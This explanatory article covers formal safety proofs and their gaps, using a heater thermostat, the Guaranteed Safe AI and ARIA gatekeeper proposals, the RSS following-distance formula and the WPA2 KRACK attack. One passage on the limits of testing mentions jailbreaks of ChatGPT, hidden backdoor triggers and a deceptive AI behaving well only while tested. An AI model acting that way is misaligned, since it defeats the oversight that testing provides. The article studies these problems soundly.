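# Formal safety guarantees and real-world safety: why a proof of safety can miss catastrophic failures

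## What a formal safety guarantee says

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system, as its designers have modelled it, never breaks a rule they have written down. Engineers have long relied on such proofs for chip designs, aircraft controllers and parts of operating systems. Since 2023, several prominent researchers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence needs them too.

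A system can be unsafe even if such a proof is flawless. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, and any such model leaves out most of the world. *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin, 1996) recounts that in 1960 the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System mistook a rising moon for a massive missile attack. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) asks whether a proof of the system's correctness would have prevented the false alarm. A proof could have shown that the programs treated every radar echo as their specification required, but if the specification's writers had not thought of the moon, programs that met it would still have raised the alarm.

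### System, environment, specification

Guarantees of this kind have the form "system S, in environment E, satisfies specification P." Logicians write this as S ∥ E ⊨ P, which means that P holds in every course of events that S and E together allow.

Suppose a thermostat controls an electric heater. S is the thermostat's rule: read the temperature once a minute, switch the heating element on if the reading is below 45 degrees, and switch it off otherwise. E describes how the heater behaves: its temperature starts at 20 degrees, rises by at most 3 degrees in a minute while the element is on, and does not rise while the element is off. P is the requirement that the temperature never exceeds 50 degrees.

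The proof is by induction. Suppose some reading is at most 48. If it is below 45, the element runs for the next minute and the temperature stays below 48. If it is between 45 and 48, the element is off and the temperature cannot rise. Either way, the temperature stays at or below 48 through the next reading. The starting temperature of 20 is also at most 48, so the heater never exceeds 48 degrees. A condition that every step preserves, like "at most 48", is called an invariant, and finding a suitable one is often the hard part of a proof.

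### Soundness, overapproximation and vacuity

A verification method is sound if everything it proves about a model is true of that model, and complete if it can prove everything that is true of the model. Safety depends on soundness, because an unsound method may certify a dangerous design, whereas an incomplete one only fails to certify some safe designs. Some incompleteness is unavoidable. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) treats an AI system's behaviours as finite strings of bits and proves that, above some level of complexity, no fixed verifier can certify every policy-compliant behaviour, however much computing power it has. A design that a sound verifier fails to certify may therefore still be safe.

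Soundness and completeness also trade off against more practical aims. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on agents built from large language models, found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable while also keeping its formal terms tied to their real meaning and leaving the agent useful.

Engineers rarely know their environment exactly, but they can often use a sound overapproximation, which is a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. If every behaviour in the model satisfies P, then every real behaviour does too. The heater's element might add 1.7 degrees a minute on a cold day and 2.4 on a warm one. The bound "at most 3" covers both, so nobody has to measure the exact rate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same method for modelling people, because no one can predict their conduct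 in detail. The model allows a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the proof must hold for all of them.

A cautious model can cause a safe design to fail verification. Suppose the engineer, unsure how fast the element can heat the room, allows for a rise of up to 10 degrees a minute. The thermostat now fails verification because the model contains a run from 44 degrees to 54, even if the actual heater would never do that. Lowering the switch-off point to 40 degrees makes the proof succeed but leaves the room cooler. The proof also depends on the assumption that the model allows everything the heater can do, and people have to support that assumption with measurements and physics.

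A guarantee can also be vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules out nothing of interest. Suppose the engineer writes by mistake that the temperature rises by at least 2 degrees and by at most 1 degree every minute. No course of events fits that description, so any specification holds "in every course of events", and a checker will approve a thermostat that never switches off. The guarantee is also vacuous if the specification only requires the heater to stay below 5,000 degrees. Verification tools can miss this kind of mistake. *Containment Verification* (2026), which presents a method for limiting what AI agents can do, acknowledges that its checks may accept a proof even though part of the safety condition holds only vacuously.

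### Four kinds of guarantee, and testing

The argument about the heater is a deductive proof, a chain of logical steps from assumptions to conclusion. It covers infinitely many temperatures and an unlimited running time, whereas a year of test readings would cover about half a million minutes in one room.

Model checking replaces the argument with exhaustive search. If the temperature is rounded to whole degrees from 0 to 60, the heater has 61 temperatures and two switch positions, or 122 states. A model checker starts from the permitted starting states and follows every step that the model allows until it has visited every state the heater can reach. Testing would cover only some of these states. If the model checker reaches a state above 50 degrees, it returns the path that led there, called a counterexample. Ten independent heaters of this sort, however, have about 7 × 10²⁰ joint states.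 Model checkers have ways of treating many states at once, but they still cannot handle large systems.

For some hazards the most that anyone can prove is a bound on probability. Suppose the relay that switches the element may stick, with a probability of at most one in a million at each switching. Over 10,000 switchings the chance of a stuck relay is at most 1 per cent, and if nothing else can overheat the heater, the chance that it passes 50 degrees is at most 1 per cent as well. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), sets this kind of target for AI:

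for every C in I, the probability that the system behaves unsafely, starting from C, is at most p.

The family I contains infinitely many plausible starting conditions, and the bound has to hold for each of them. A test suite estimates an average failure rate over a finite list of questions, and that average can be low even if the system nearly always fails under one condition.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from very many numbers adjusted during training. Researchers can seldom prove anything useful about a network for all possible inputs, so they often prove something about the inputs close to a single one. If f is the network and x an input, the certificate guarantees that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Suppose the thermostat reads a dial through a camera and a network. The certificate might show that changing each pixel of a particular picture by up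 to 1 per cent never alters the reading. This covers far more pictures than anyone could test, but it does not cover the next picture, taken in different light, or show that the original reading was right. Dalrymple points out that a rule about a system's inputs and outputs can capture this sort of robustness but no physical kind of safety, because a specification of physical safety has to refer to events in the environment.

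Testing checks particular scenarios, while verification covers every case within a model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adds that the guarantee is only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, one can conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure, if its failures occur independently. The inference also assumes that road conditions stay the same, and the paper notes that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

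Testing has an advantage over a formal proof because a road test runs the real machine, with its real sensors and brakes, and can expose a problem that nobody thought to include in the model.

The same paper ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc tests are at level 1, and automated tools that search for failing inputs are at levels 4 and 5. At level 8, the tool can also show users how much of the system's possible behaviour it has left unexamined. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, which includes a proof that the probability is zero in the model. Level 10 is the same, but with a proof short enough for a person to read. The paper counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

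### The two proposals for AI

Two papers drew wide attention to the idea of applying these methods to advanced AI. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that would match or surpass people across most kinds of mental work. Like security engineers, they assume a capable and hostile opponent. If no proof rules a flaw out, a powerful AI may well find it, and will exploit it if the AI or whoever controls it is malicious. They argue that evidence and belief offer poor protection, because a clever adversary can fabricate evidence and manipulate beliefs. They consider mathematical proof more secure because, however intelligent an AI becomes, "it can't do what's provably impossible".

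Tegmark and Omohundro's design covers both software and hardware. Deployed programs would be proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which each program comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Processors would run only such programs. "Provable contracts", rules that secure hardware enforces before it permits an action, would govern drones, chip factories and laboratory equipment, including DNA synthesisers. Critics dispute the DNA synthesiser example. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI. Neural networks would discover algorithms and search for proofs, but mostly would not be deployed themselves, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider their inner workings too messy to verify.

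The paper's title calls this the only path to controllable AGI, and the argument for "only" comes from logic. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, the authors reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This is right for a finite model, since checking every state would itself be a proof. But a proof can be far too long for anyone to find, so a system may be perfectly safe even if nobody has a proof. The authors allow for this, and answer that people would then have to make decisions without knowing that they were safe. The theorem also covers only what follows from the axioms. If the axioms misdescribe the hardware or its surroundings, an AI can do in reality what the proof rules out.

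Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 that includes Tegmark and Omohundro as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gathered this and related work under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. Their architecture has three components:

- A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI then observes. The probabilities express chance, and the use of a whole set of distributions leaves room for what the modellers do not know.
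- A safety specification assigns to each policy (a rule for choosing actions) and each world model a number between 0 and 1, for instance the probability that nobody comes to harm.
- A verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permissible range.

This has the same general form, with the AI's policy as S, the world model as E and the specification as P. The guarantee needs a world model because most harms are consequences of a system's outputs. A rule can forbid certain words or commands by referring only to the outputs, but a rule against injuring people makes sense only with an account of which actions lead to injury.

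The contents of the three components vary enormously with the task. One of the paper's examples is translating a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain security holes, and the world model covers the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Verification researchers would recognise this as a hard problem of a familiar type. Another example is an AI that proposes interventions to stabilise the climate, using a model of climate dynamics as its world model. People disagree about whether anyone can build adequate models for tasks like that.

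Interest in formal guarantees comes from the weakness of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer could plant a hidden trigger in a model and make it cryptographically hard to detect. A deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only until it ends. Conditions also change after deployment, partly because of the AI itself. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports using explicit models and calculation, but it gives less support to formal proof, because most bridges are built without it.

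The scheme relies on a gatekeeper, a checkpoint between the AI and the world. In the version that Dalrymple set out for ARIA, domain experts and AI assistants first build the world model and the specification together, and people audit every change. An AI system then searches for a controller and for a proof that the controller keeps the probability of harm below the agreed limit. It submits the proof as a certificate, a file detailed enough for a simple, formally verified program to check. The operators deploy the controller only if that program accepts the certificate. Developers can also apply the same check to single outputs, so that a plan or a piece of code takes effect only after its proof has passed.

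People can use proofs from an AI they do not trust, because a correct checker will reject any invalid proof, even if the AI that wrote it has bad intentions. Finding a proof may require searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length, but checking one is quick. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for the Metamath proof language whose running time is proportional to the proof's length.

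*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100 per cent guarantee given specified assumptions, but adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most capable AI systems. ARIA's programme has since moved its emphasis from the gatekeeper to verification tools and the resilience of society, as Ammann explained in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis.

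### Where harm gets past a valid proof

A machine with a valid safety proof can still be unsafe because of three gaps. The specification gap is the difference between what the specification forbids and what people would count as harm. For example, the heater could stay below 50 degrees but give its owner an electric shock. The world-model gap is the difference between how the modelled environment behaves and how the real one does. Somebody might hang a towel over the heater, making the temperature climb by 6 degrees a minute. The implementation gap is the difference between the system in the proof and the machine that runs. The relay might weld shut, so that the "off" command no longer cuts the current.

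Small programs have such gaps too. The function leftpad adds characters to the front of a text until it reaches a given length, and programmers have written several versions with machine-checked proofs. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* reports that one version adds too few dashes in front of a Hebrew letter with vowel marks. Unicode, the standard encoding for text, can store the letter and its marks as separate characters, so the program counts several characters where a reader sees one letter. The proof is still valid because it uses the program's count.

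*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for software that AI agents write. It distinguishes a requirement gap from a model gap, which includes any mismatch between source code and deployed behaviour. It also identifies an evaluation gap, which opens when the checking procedure passes a program that breaks the stated requirements in some case the model allows. Incomplete tests leave this gap open. A sound proof closes it, provided that the trusted base (everything the proof relies on without proving it, such as the proof checker) works. The requirement and model gaps remain, and the paper argues that no one can generally certify them closed in an open, changing world.

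When a requirement is already formal, as a data format may be, engineers can sometimes prove that the specification matches it. For requirements in ordinary language, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) leaves the final decision to an authorised person, because it holds that no computation can determine whether the specification matches the requirement.

People who work on proofs already know this. Paulson (2025), a developer of proof assistants, grants in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that theorems about the real world are theorems about mathematical models of it, and that even a model that is accurate today may fail tomorrow. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer whose textbook Tegmark and Omohundro praise, was more sceptical. In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two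 formal models". The disagreement is over how closely people can make the models match reality, and for which systems.

A separate objection is that even a guarantee without gaps would protect nobody if the system it covered were so weak, slow or expensive that everyone chose an unproven rival. Dalrymple built his programme around this objection. He set out to test the doubts that training a provably safe system would not be economically competitive and that, even if it were possible, the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead.

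## A worked example: the proven safe distance for a self-driving car

Keeping a safe distance from the car in front is simple enough that we can write out a formal guarantee for it in full, including its assumptions and drawbacks. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed such a guarantee in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, as part of a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, then a division of Intel.

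They began by doubting that road testing could show a self-driving car to be safe enough. Human driving causes a death about once every million hours, and they thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. A developer would have to drive on the order of 30 billion miles to demonstrate a rate of one death in a billion hours, and then start again after any change to the planning software. A proof about the car's decisions would avoid this testing.

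RSS expresses in mathematics the "duty of care" from tort law, which is the duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. It has five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can without causing another. The first rule gives the safe following distance.

### Deriving the distance

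Two cars drive along a single lane, and neither ever rolls backwards. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. In the worst case, the rear car keeps accelerating throughout its reaction time and then brakes only as hard as the model requires.

Let v be the rear car's speed and u the front car's. The rear car takes time ρ to react, accelerates at a rate of at most a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B.

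- While reacting, the rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
- A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed s travels s²/2b before it stops, so the rear car covers a further (v + aρ)²/2b.
- The front car covers u²/2B before it stops.

The gap has to make up the difference:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

If this comes out negative, the formula sets d to zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough as long as the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, because after their speeds match, the front car is slower and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

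Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 15.25 m while reacting, reaches 31 m/s, and needs another 31²/8 = 120.1 m to stop, for a total of 135.4 m. The front car stops in 30²/16 = 56.3 m, so the safe gap is 79.1 m. If the rear car can count on braking at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 80.1 m and the safe gap to 39.1 m.

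In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The rear car must then make the "proper response", which is to accelerate by no more than a during the reaction time and then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car is an induction, like the one for the heater. The car starts at a safe gap, and a collision cannot happen before the gap becomes unsafe. Once the gap is unsafe, the proper response brings the car back to a safe gap or to a standstill without a collision. The same argument applies to every later dangerous moment. Here S is the response rule, E is a front car that never brakes harder than B or reverses, and P is the absence of rear-end collisions.

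In traffic, the car works out its response to each of the other vehicles separately and follows the strictest one. This requires little computation, and the definitions are designed so that the separate responses do not contradict one another.

Other researchers have since made the logic more exact. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that RSS gave equations for the cars' motion but did not state the driving rules in formal logic, so nobody could derive their logical consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine control decisions with continuous movement, to prove that the model of motion along the lane avoids collisions and is optimal.

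### Safety as freedom from blame

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove that the car will never be responsible for an accident. They define responsibility by their own rules, under which a road user is responsible for a collision if it failed to make the proper response. They do not try to prove that the car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop other cars from driving into it, and a rule against ever being in that position "amounts to staying in the parking lot". They also prove that if every road user follows the rules, no collisions occur.

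The difference between causing no accidents and having none is clearest with pedestrians. Suppose someone is waiting at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. If she steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, it must brake. If she steps out later and the car hits her, in the paper's words "the vehicle is not responsible". The paper concludes that the car may approach at normal speed. Similarly, a car passing a parked vehicle may assume that no hidden child will run out from behind it, so a child who did run out could be killed without contradicting the theorem.

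In some crashes, RSS holds neither party responsible. Suppose a car follows another at the safe distance of 79 m, and the leader swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The follower needs up to 135 m to stop. It must swerve too if it can do so safely, but a car alongside may prevent that. If it hits the stationary vehicle, it is not to blame, because it was entitled to assume that the leader was also keeping a safe distance. The leader broke the rules but did not collide with anyone. RSS's designers considered requiring cars to guard against this case but decided against it. Even with very strong braking of 10 m/s², a car at 30 m/s would need a gap of about 45 m, and they note that motorway drivers often keep much less.

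A self-driving car needs some standard of this kind, because it could not drive if it planned for the worst possible conduct by everyone. The law also requires only reasonable care from people. But the paper opens with a target for deaths per hour of driving, and the theorem about responsibility does not limit that number. The number of deaths also depends on how often others break the rules, which we can learn only from road data.

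### Breaking an assumption

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops in 45 m. The rear car then needs a gap of 90.4 m but has only 79.1 m, so safety is no longer guaranteed. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the minimum the model requires, it hits the stationary front car at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). But it may brake harder, and 4.5 m/s² would be enough to avoid the crash.

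Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out this weakness themselves. The rear car cannot know how good the front car's brakes are, and if they are better than assumed, the proof no longer holds. Engineers can choose a larger B, but this increases the gap. With unlimited front braking, the rear car must treat every car ahead as already stopped, and the gap becomes 135 m. They therefore describe the choice of parameters as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and argue that regulators should make it.

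A mistake about the car's own brakes can be worse. If the road is wet and the rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 4, it needs a gap of 119 m. With a 79 m gap, it hits the front car at about 56 km/h.

The most detailed critique, *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), works through the physics that the formula leaves out. It was not a hostile review, since it came from a project that Intel funded to validate and improve the model, and Weast was an Intel engineer. An undated set of slides also lists Weast as Mobileye's vice president for automated vehicle standards.

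Braking depends on friction, which varies with the tyres and the surface. With some tyres the coefficient of friction exceeds 1, so a rigorous proof cannot set an upper limit on the front car's braking unless someone controls which tyres people fit. On a 6 per cent downhill grade, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 0.6 m/s², which increases the 79 m in the example to about 95 m. A car in a tight bend uses part of its grip to turn and has less left for stopping. Local weather reports are of limited help because friction depends on the strip of road under each tyre. The front car may be braking on a cleared track through the snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice.

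The resulting safe distances vary widely. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate a safe gap of 40.5 m if the follower can brake at 0.6 g or better and the leader at no more than 1 g (g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s²). If the follower is on ice and can count on only 0.05 g, the gap is 695 m. A car that always allowed for the worst case would keep that distance even on dry roads, and Koopman and colleagues doubt that anyone would want such a car.

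Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can fail when the follower has better brakes than the leader. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the follower can brake at 8 m/s² or more while the leader can brake at 4 m/s² at most. The follower has the shorter stopping distance, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the gap closes by 0.75 m during the reaction time and by another 1.1 m before the speeds match, so at any gap under about 1.9 m the cars collide while both are still moving. The original proof assumes that the follower's brakes are weaker, but the lemma it supports omits this condition. Koopman and colleagues added a term to cover the case. A program that applied the published formula literally would have allowed such a gap, though few people would choose to follow even at 2 m on a motorway.

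To deal with changing conditions, they propose dividing the roads and weather a car may encounter into many small regions, which they call micro-operational design domains. One might cover flat, dry road and another icy hills. Each has its own bounds on braking, so engineers can prove a safe distance for each. The car switches between them using maps, weather data and its own sensors.

They admit that this might look like "just shuffling uncertainty around". The scheme does bring a large practical gain, since a car on a dry road can use the safe distance for dry roads. But the proof now holds only if the car has chosen the right region, which is a matter of probability. If it chooses "dry road" just before a patch of ice, it has no guarantee when it most needs one. The scheme can also use clues that the rules of blame ignore. If a ball rolls into the street, the car can slow almost to a crawl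 because it expects a child to follow.

The RSS paper had already addressed part of this criticism by allowing different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow. In a follow-up, *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) conceded that accidents would still happen when brakes failed or sensors missed a car. Assuming that such failures occur in one of every 100 dangerous situations, they estimated that a driver-assistance version of RSS, with an attentive human at the wheel, would prevent about 99 per cent of accidents. They gave no measurements to support the assumed failure rate, and they said that the same rate would be a very bad result for a car that drives itself.

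Better parameters do not help when the sensors fail to detect a car. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that if the system misses the vehicle in front, nobody can guarantee that it will obey even the first rule.

### The price in traffic

Longer gaps leave room for fewer cars. If each car is 5 m long and follows at 79.1 m, it takes up 84.1 m of lane. At 30 m/s, 108 km of traffic passes a fixed point in an hour, or about 1,280 cars. With gaps of 39.1 m, about 2,450 cars would pass.

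Two familiar rules of thumb give distances between these figures. One is to stay two seconds behind the car in front. The other, the German "half the speedometer" rule, is to keep a gap in metres equal to half one's speed in km/h.

| Rule for the gap | Gap at 30 m/s | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| RSS, with the front car treated as stationary | 135 m | 770 |
| RSS, own braking 4 m/s² | 79 m | 1,280 |
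| Two seconds | 60 m | 1,660 |
| Half the speedometer | 54 m | 1,830 |
| RSS, own braking 6 m/s² | 39 m | 2,450 |

These are upper limits, because they assume every car keeps exactly the minimum gap. Many human drivers follow more closely than either rule of thumb advises. If motorway drivers often keep less than 45 m at this speed, as the RSS paper reports, a busy lane can carry more than 2,160 cars an hour. RSS with own braking of 4 m/s² would cut that by at least 40 per cent. Slowing down would not fully recover the loss. Flow under RSS rises as speed falls, because braking distance grows with the square of speed, but it peaks at about 1,890 cars an hour at around 33 km/h.

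By this measure, RSS has no downside for traffic if the car's own braking is set at 6 m/s². Whether the guarantee is practical therefore depends on how much braking can be guaranteed, which puts pressure on engineers to choose an optimistic number. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applied RSS to drone recordings of German motorways and chose 6 m/s² so that the distances would roughly match the half-the-speedometer rule. This is reasonable for sorting recorded traffic into safe and dangerous situations, but as the basis of a safety proof it would be circular, because it would infer how well people's brakes must work from the distances they already keep.

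Mobileye and Intel have always presented RSS as good for traffic. *Vision Zero* proposes a system that brakes gently as soon as the gap becomes unsafe. Present emergency braking waits until a collision is one or two seconds away at the current closing speed, which the paper shows does little to protect a driver who follows too closely. A car doing 10 m/s behind one doing 9.99 m/s could be 3 cm from its bumper without triggering a system set to two seconds. *Vision Zero* claims that preventive braking would maintain the road's throughput because it intervenes only when a driver is careless, whereas lowering a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h lengthens every journey by two thirds. However, the paper gives no figures for lane capacity, and gentle braking needs more room. Building up to 4 m/s² over one second, rather than braking that hard immediately, adds about 15 m to the stopping distance from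 30 m/s. Intel's *How designing an AV safety model enabled better safety solutions for human* (2019) went further and promised "huge upside potential for traffic flow".

Automated cars can increase road capacity under rules other than RSS. In a simulation in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2009), each additional 1 per cent of cars with adaptive cruise control raised capacity by about 0.3 per cent, given a suitable strategy. Those cars did not keep RSS distances, so the result does not show that cars can meet a worst-case guarantee without reducing capacity.

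The proven safe distance can also be shorter if the car can swerve as well as brake. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) derives distances for this case, and at high speeds they are shorter than the RSS distances. They depend on the added assumption that the car has room to swerve.

### How the model is used now

RSS can monitor unverified software. In the design that *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) studies, a complex driving program controls the car while the RSS condition holds. When the condition fails, a simple backup controller takes over and carries out the proper response, then hands control back once there is a comfortable margin. The proof has to cover only the condition and the backup controller.

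The industry has standardised the kind of assumption RSS depends on. IEEE 2846, published by the engineering standards body IEEE (2022), defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. The standard covers safety models in general, and a companion paper shows how several of them use its assumptions. The working group issued a recommended practice for applying the standard in April 2025 and an amendment with more scenarios and types of road user in May 2026, according to a status report from IEEE (2026). The group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Mobileye is not a voting member, though it could be one of four non-voting companies that the report does not name. The RSS paper proposed that regulation set the parameters, whereas companies write and vote on this standard.

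Regulators have adopted shorter distances for some manoeuvres. UN Regulation 171, which applies in the European Union and Japan among other places, covers systems that assist a human driver. When such a system changes lane, it must leave the car behind enough room to react within 1.4 seconds, brake at 3 m/s² until the speeds match, and still be one second behind. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the required gap is 30 m, compared with 79 m in the RSS example. The regulation's formula assumes that the lane-changing car holds its speed, while RSS allows for it braking as hard as it can.

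Some cars on sale do not leave even that much room. Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, tested driver-assistance systems in live traffic on a motorway near Nashville, where the UN rules do not apply. Of the three designs with enough data to judge their safety margins, none met the UN requirement, and all sometimes forced the car behind to slow down. Stricter rules would also have a drawback. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow*, point out that the critical distances in a related UN regulation inevitably affect traffic flow.

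Researchers still build on RSS, often using it as a measuring tool. *ScenePilot* (2026) generates difficult test situations for self-driving software. It adjusts the RSS distances to be closer to the physical limits, because the originals are "intentionally conservative" and would label many survivable situations unsafe. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to driving functions that run outside the car. Any connection delay then counts as reaction time, and in the example at 30 m/s, each extra tenth of a second adds nearly 5 m to the safe gap.

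## When the definition of safety is too narrow

People on the road care about injuries, but the safe-distance theorem only addresses who is to blame for them. This mismatch, called a specification gap, remains even if the model of the world is accurate and the machine runs exactly as designed.

A valid proof rules out every course of events that violates the specification. The specification gap consists of the courses of events that people would count as harmful but that the specification allows. A specification can also forbid harmless events, which makes the system less useful. Engineers can usually shrink the gap by forbidding more, but then they tend to forbid more harmless events too.

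Sometimes V omits a harm, such as the electric shock from the heater, because nobody thought of it. The engineer could have added the casing's voltage to the model and required it to stay at zero.

Sometimes the specification limits a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies the harm. The heater's specification uses the temperature at the sensor as a proxy for burns, but a child can still touch the much hotter element. Certificates for image classifiers also rely on a proxy, because they guarantee only that the answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong.

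A harm can also affect something outside the model. Suppose the heater overloads a circuit that also powers a neighbour's medical equipment. The model contains only a temperature and a switch position, so a run that cuts power to the equipment looks identical to one that does not. No rule about temperatures and switch positions can forbid one and allow the other. The engineer has to expand the model before she can write the right rule.

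### How WPA2 broke without breaking its proofs

In 2017, every protected Wi-Fi network used the WPA2 standard or its predecessor, WPA. Researchers had proved the main parts of WPA2 secure, and those proofs remain correct, but an attacker could still read people's traffic.

When a phone joins a home network, it and the access point (the router's radio) already share a secret derived from the password. They then carry out a four-way handshake, which confirms that both know the secret and gives them a fresh session key:

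1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The phone chooses a random number of its own and sends it back. Each side can now compute the session key from the shared secret, the two random numbers and the two devices' hardware addresses.
3. The access point sends a further key, used for messages to the whole network.
4. The phone sends an acknowledgement and installs the session key, which means that it starts to encrypt its data with it. The access point installs the key when the acknowledgement arrives.

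Each packet of data then gets a number. The device feeds the session key and the packet number into a cipher, which produces a stream of random-looking bits K. It combines this stream with the message M to get the encrypted packet C = M ⊕ K, where ⊕ flips each bit of M that lines up with a 1 in K.

The same key and number always produce the same K. If a device uses a number twice, an eavesdropper can combine the two packets, and K cancels out:

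C₁ ⊕ C₂ = M₁ ⊕ M₂

Anyone who can guess M₁ can then work out M₂, and a lot of network traffic is easy to guess. The standard therefore sets the packet counter to its starting value when the device installs a key, and the counter only goes up from there.

He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) formally proved that the handshake was correct. Their proof, which had a separate part for each section of the protocol, established that the session key stays secret and that each side knows whom it is dealing with. Other researchers proved that the encryption is secure as long as no packet number repeats under the same key.

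*Key Reinstallation Attacks*, published by Vanhoef and Piessens in 2017, describes an attack that makes the packet numbers repeat. Radio messages often get lost, so the access point sends message 3 again if it receives no acknowledgement. An attacker positioned between the two devices only has to block the acknowledgement to trigger this. The phone has already begun to send data when the repeated message arrives. If it follows the standard, it accepts the message, installs the same session key again and resets its packet counter, so it reuses the same packet numbers.

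With the most common form of encryption, the attacker could decrypt packets and replay old ones. This let the attacker take over a connection and insert malicious data into an unencrypted web page. With two other forms, the attacker could also forge packets. The attack was worse against some Linux and Android devices, which installed a key made entirely of zeros. In a shorter account under the same title, Vanhoef traces the all-zero key to a remark in the standard that suggested clearing parts of the key from memory after installation.

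None of this contradicts the theorems:

- The handshake proof guarantees a secret key and confirmed identities. The attacker never learns the session key and cannot impersonate either device in the handshake.
- The encryption proof guarantees privacy if no packet number repeats under one key. The attack makes this condition false, so the guarantee no longer applies.
- To join the two results, someone would have had to prove that the handshake never makes a device reuse packet numbers under the same key. It was false.

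The secrecy of the key had served as a proxy for the secrecy of the messages. The 2005 model also did not cover the part of the system where the harm occurred. Vanhoef explains that the proofs did not model when a device should install the negotiated key, so they did not distinguish a run that installed it once from a run that installed it twice.

*Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties*, by Singh, Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues, shows that the list of security properties was too short even for a model detailed enough to include the attack. The researchers built models that were vulnerable to the attack and checked them against the security properties that the standard requires of the handshake. The models violated none of these properties. The researchers then wrote an additional property that the vulnerable models did violate, and showed that enforcing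 it stops the attack.

A proof that a device's software met the standard would not have helped either. Windows and iOS 10 violated the standard by refusing to accept a repeat of message 3, which protected them from this form of the attack, though not from a variant that targets the key for messages to the whole network. A verifier would have rejected their code and approved the code of a device that followed the standard and reinstalled the key.

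In the blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that the failure happened because people had studied the handshake and the encryption closely, but apparently nobody had studied the two connected together. He thought this was because the number of cases grows exponentially as one adds parts to a protocol. One reader disagreed, replying that a proof of the combination would have been easy and would have exposed the bug, if the IEEE, the standards body, had required one. Green also blamed the IEEE because it drafted its standards in private meetings and outside researchers had difficulty obtaining them.

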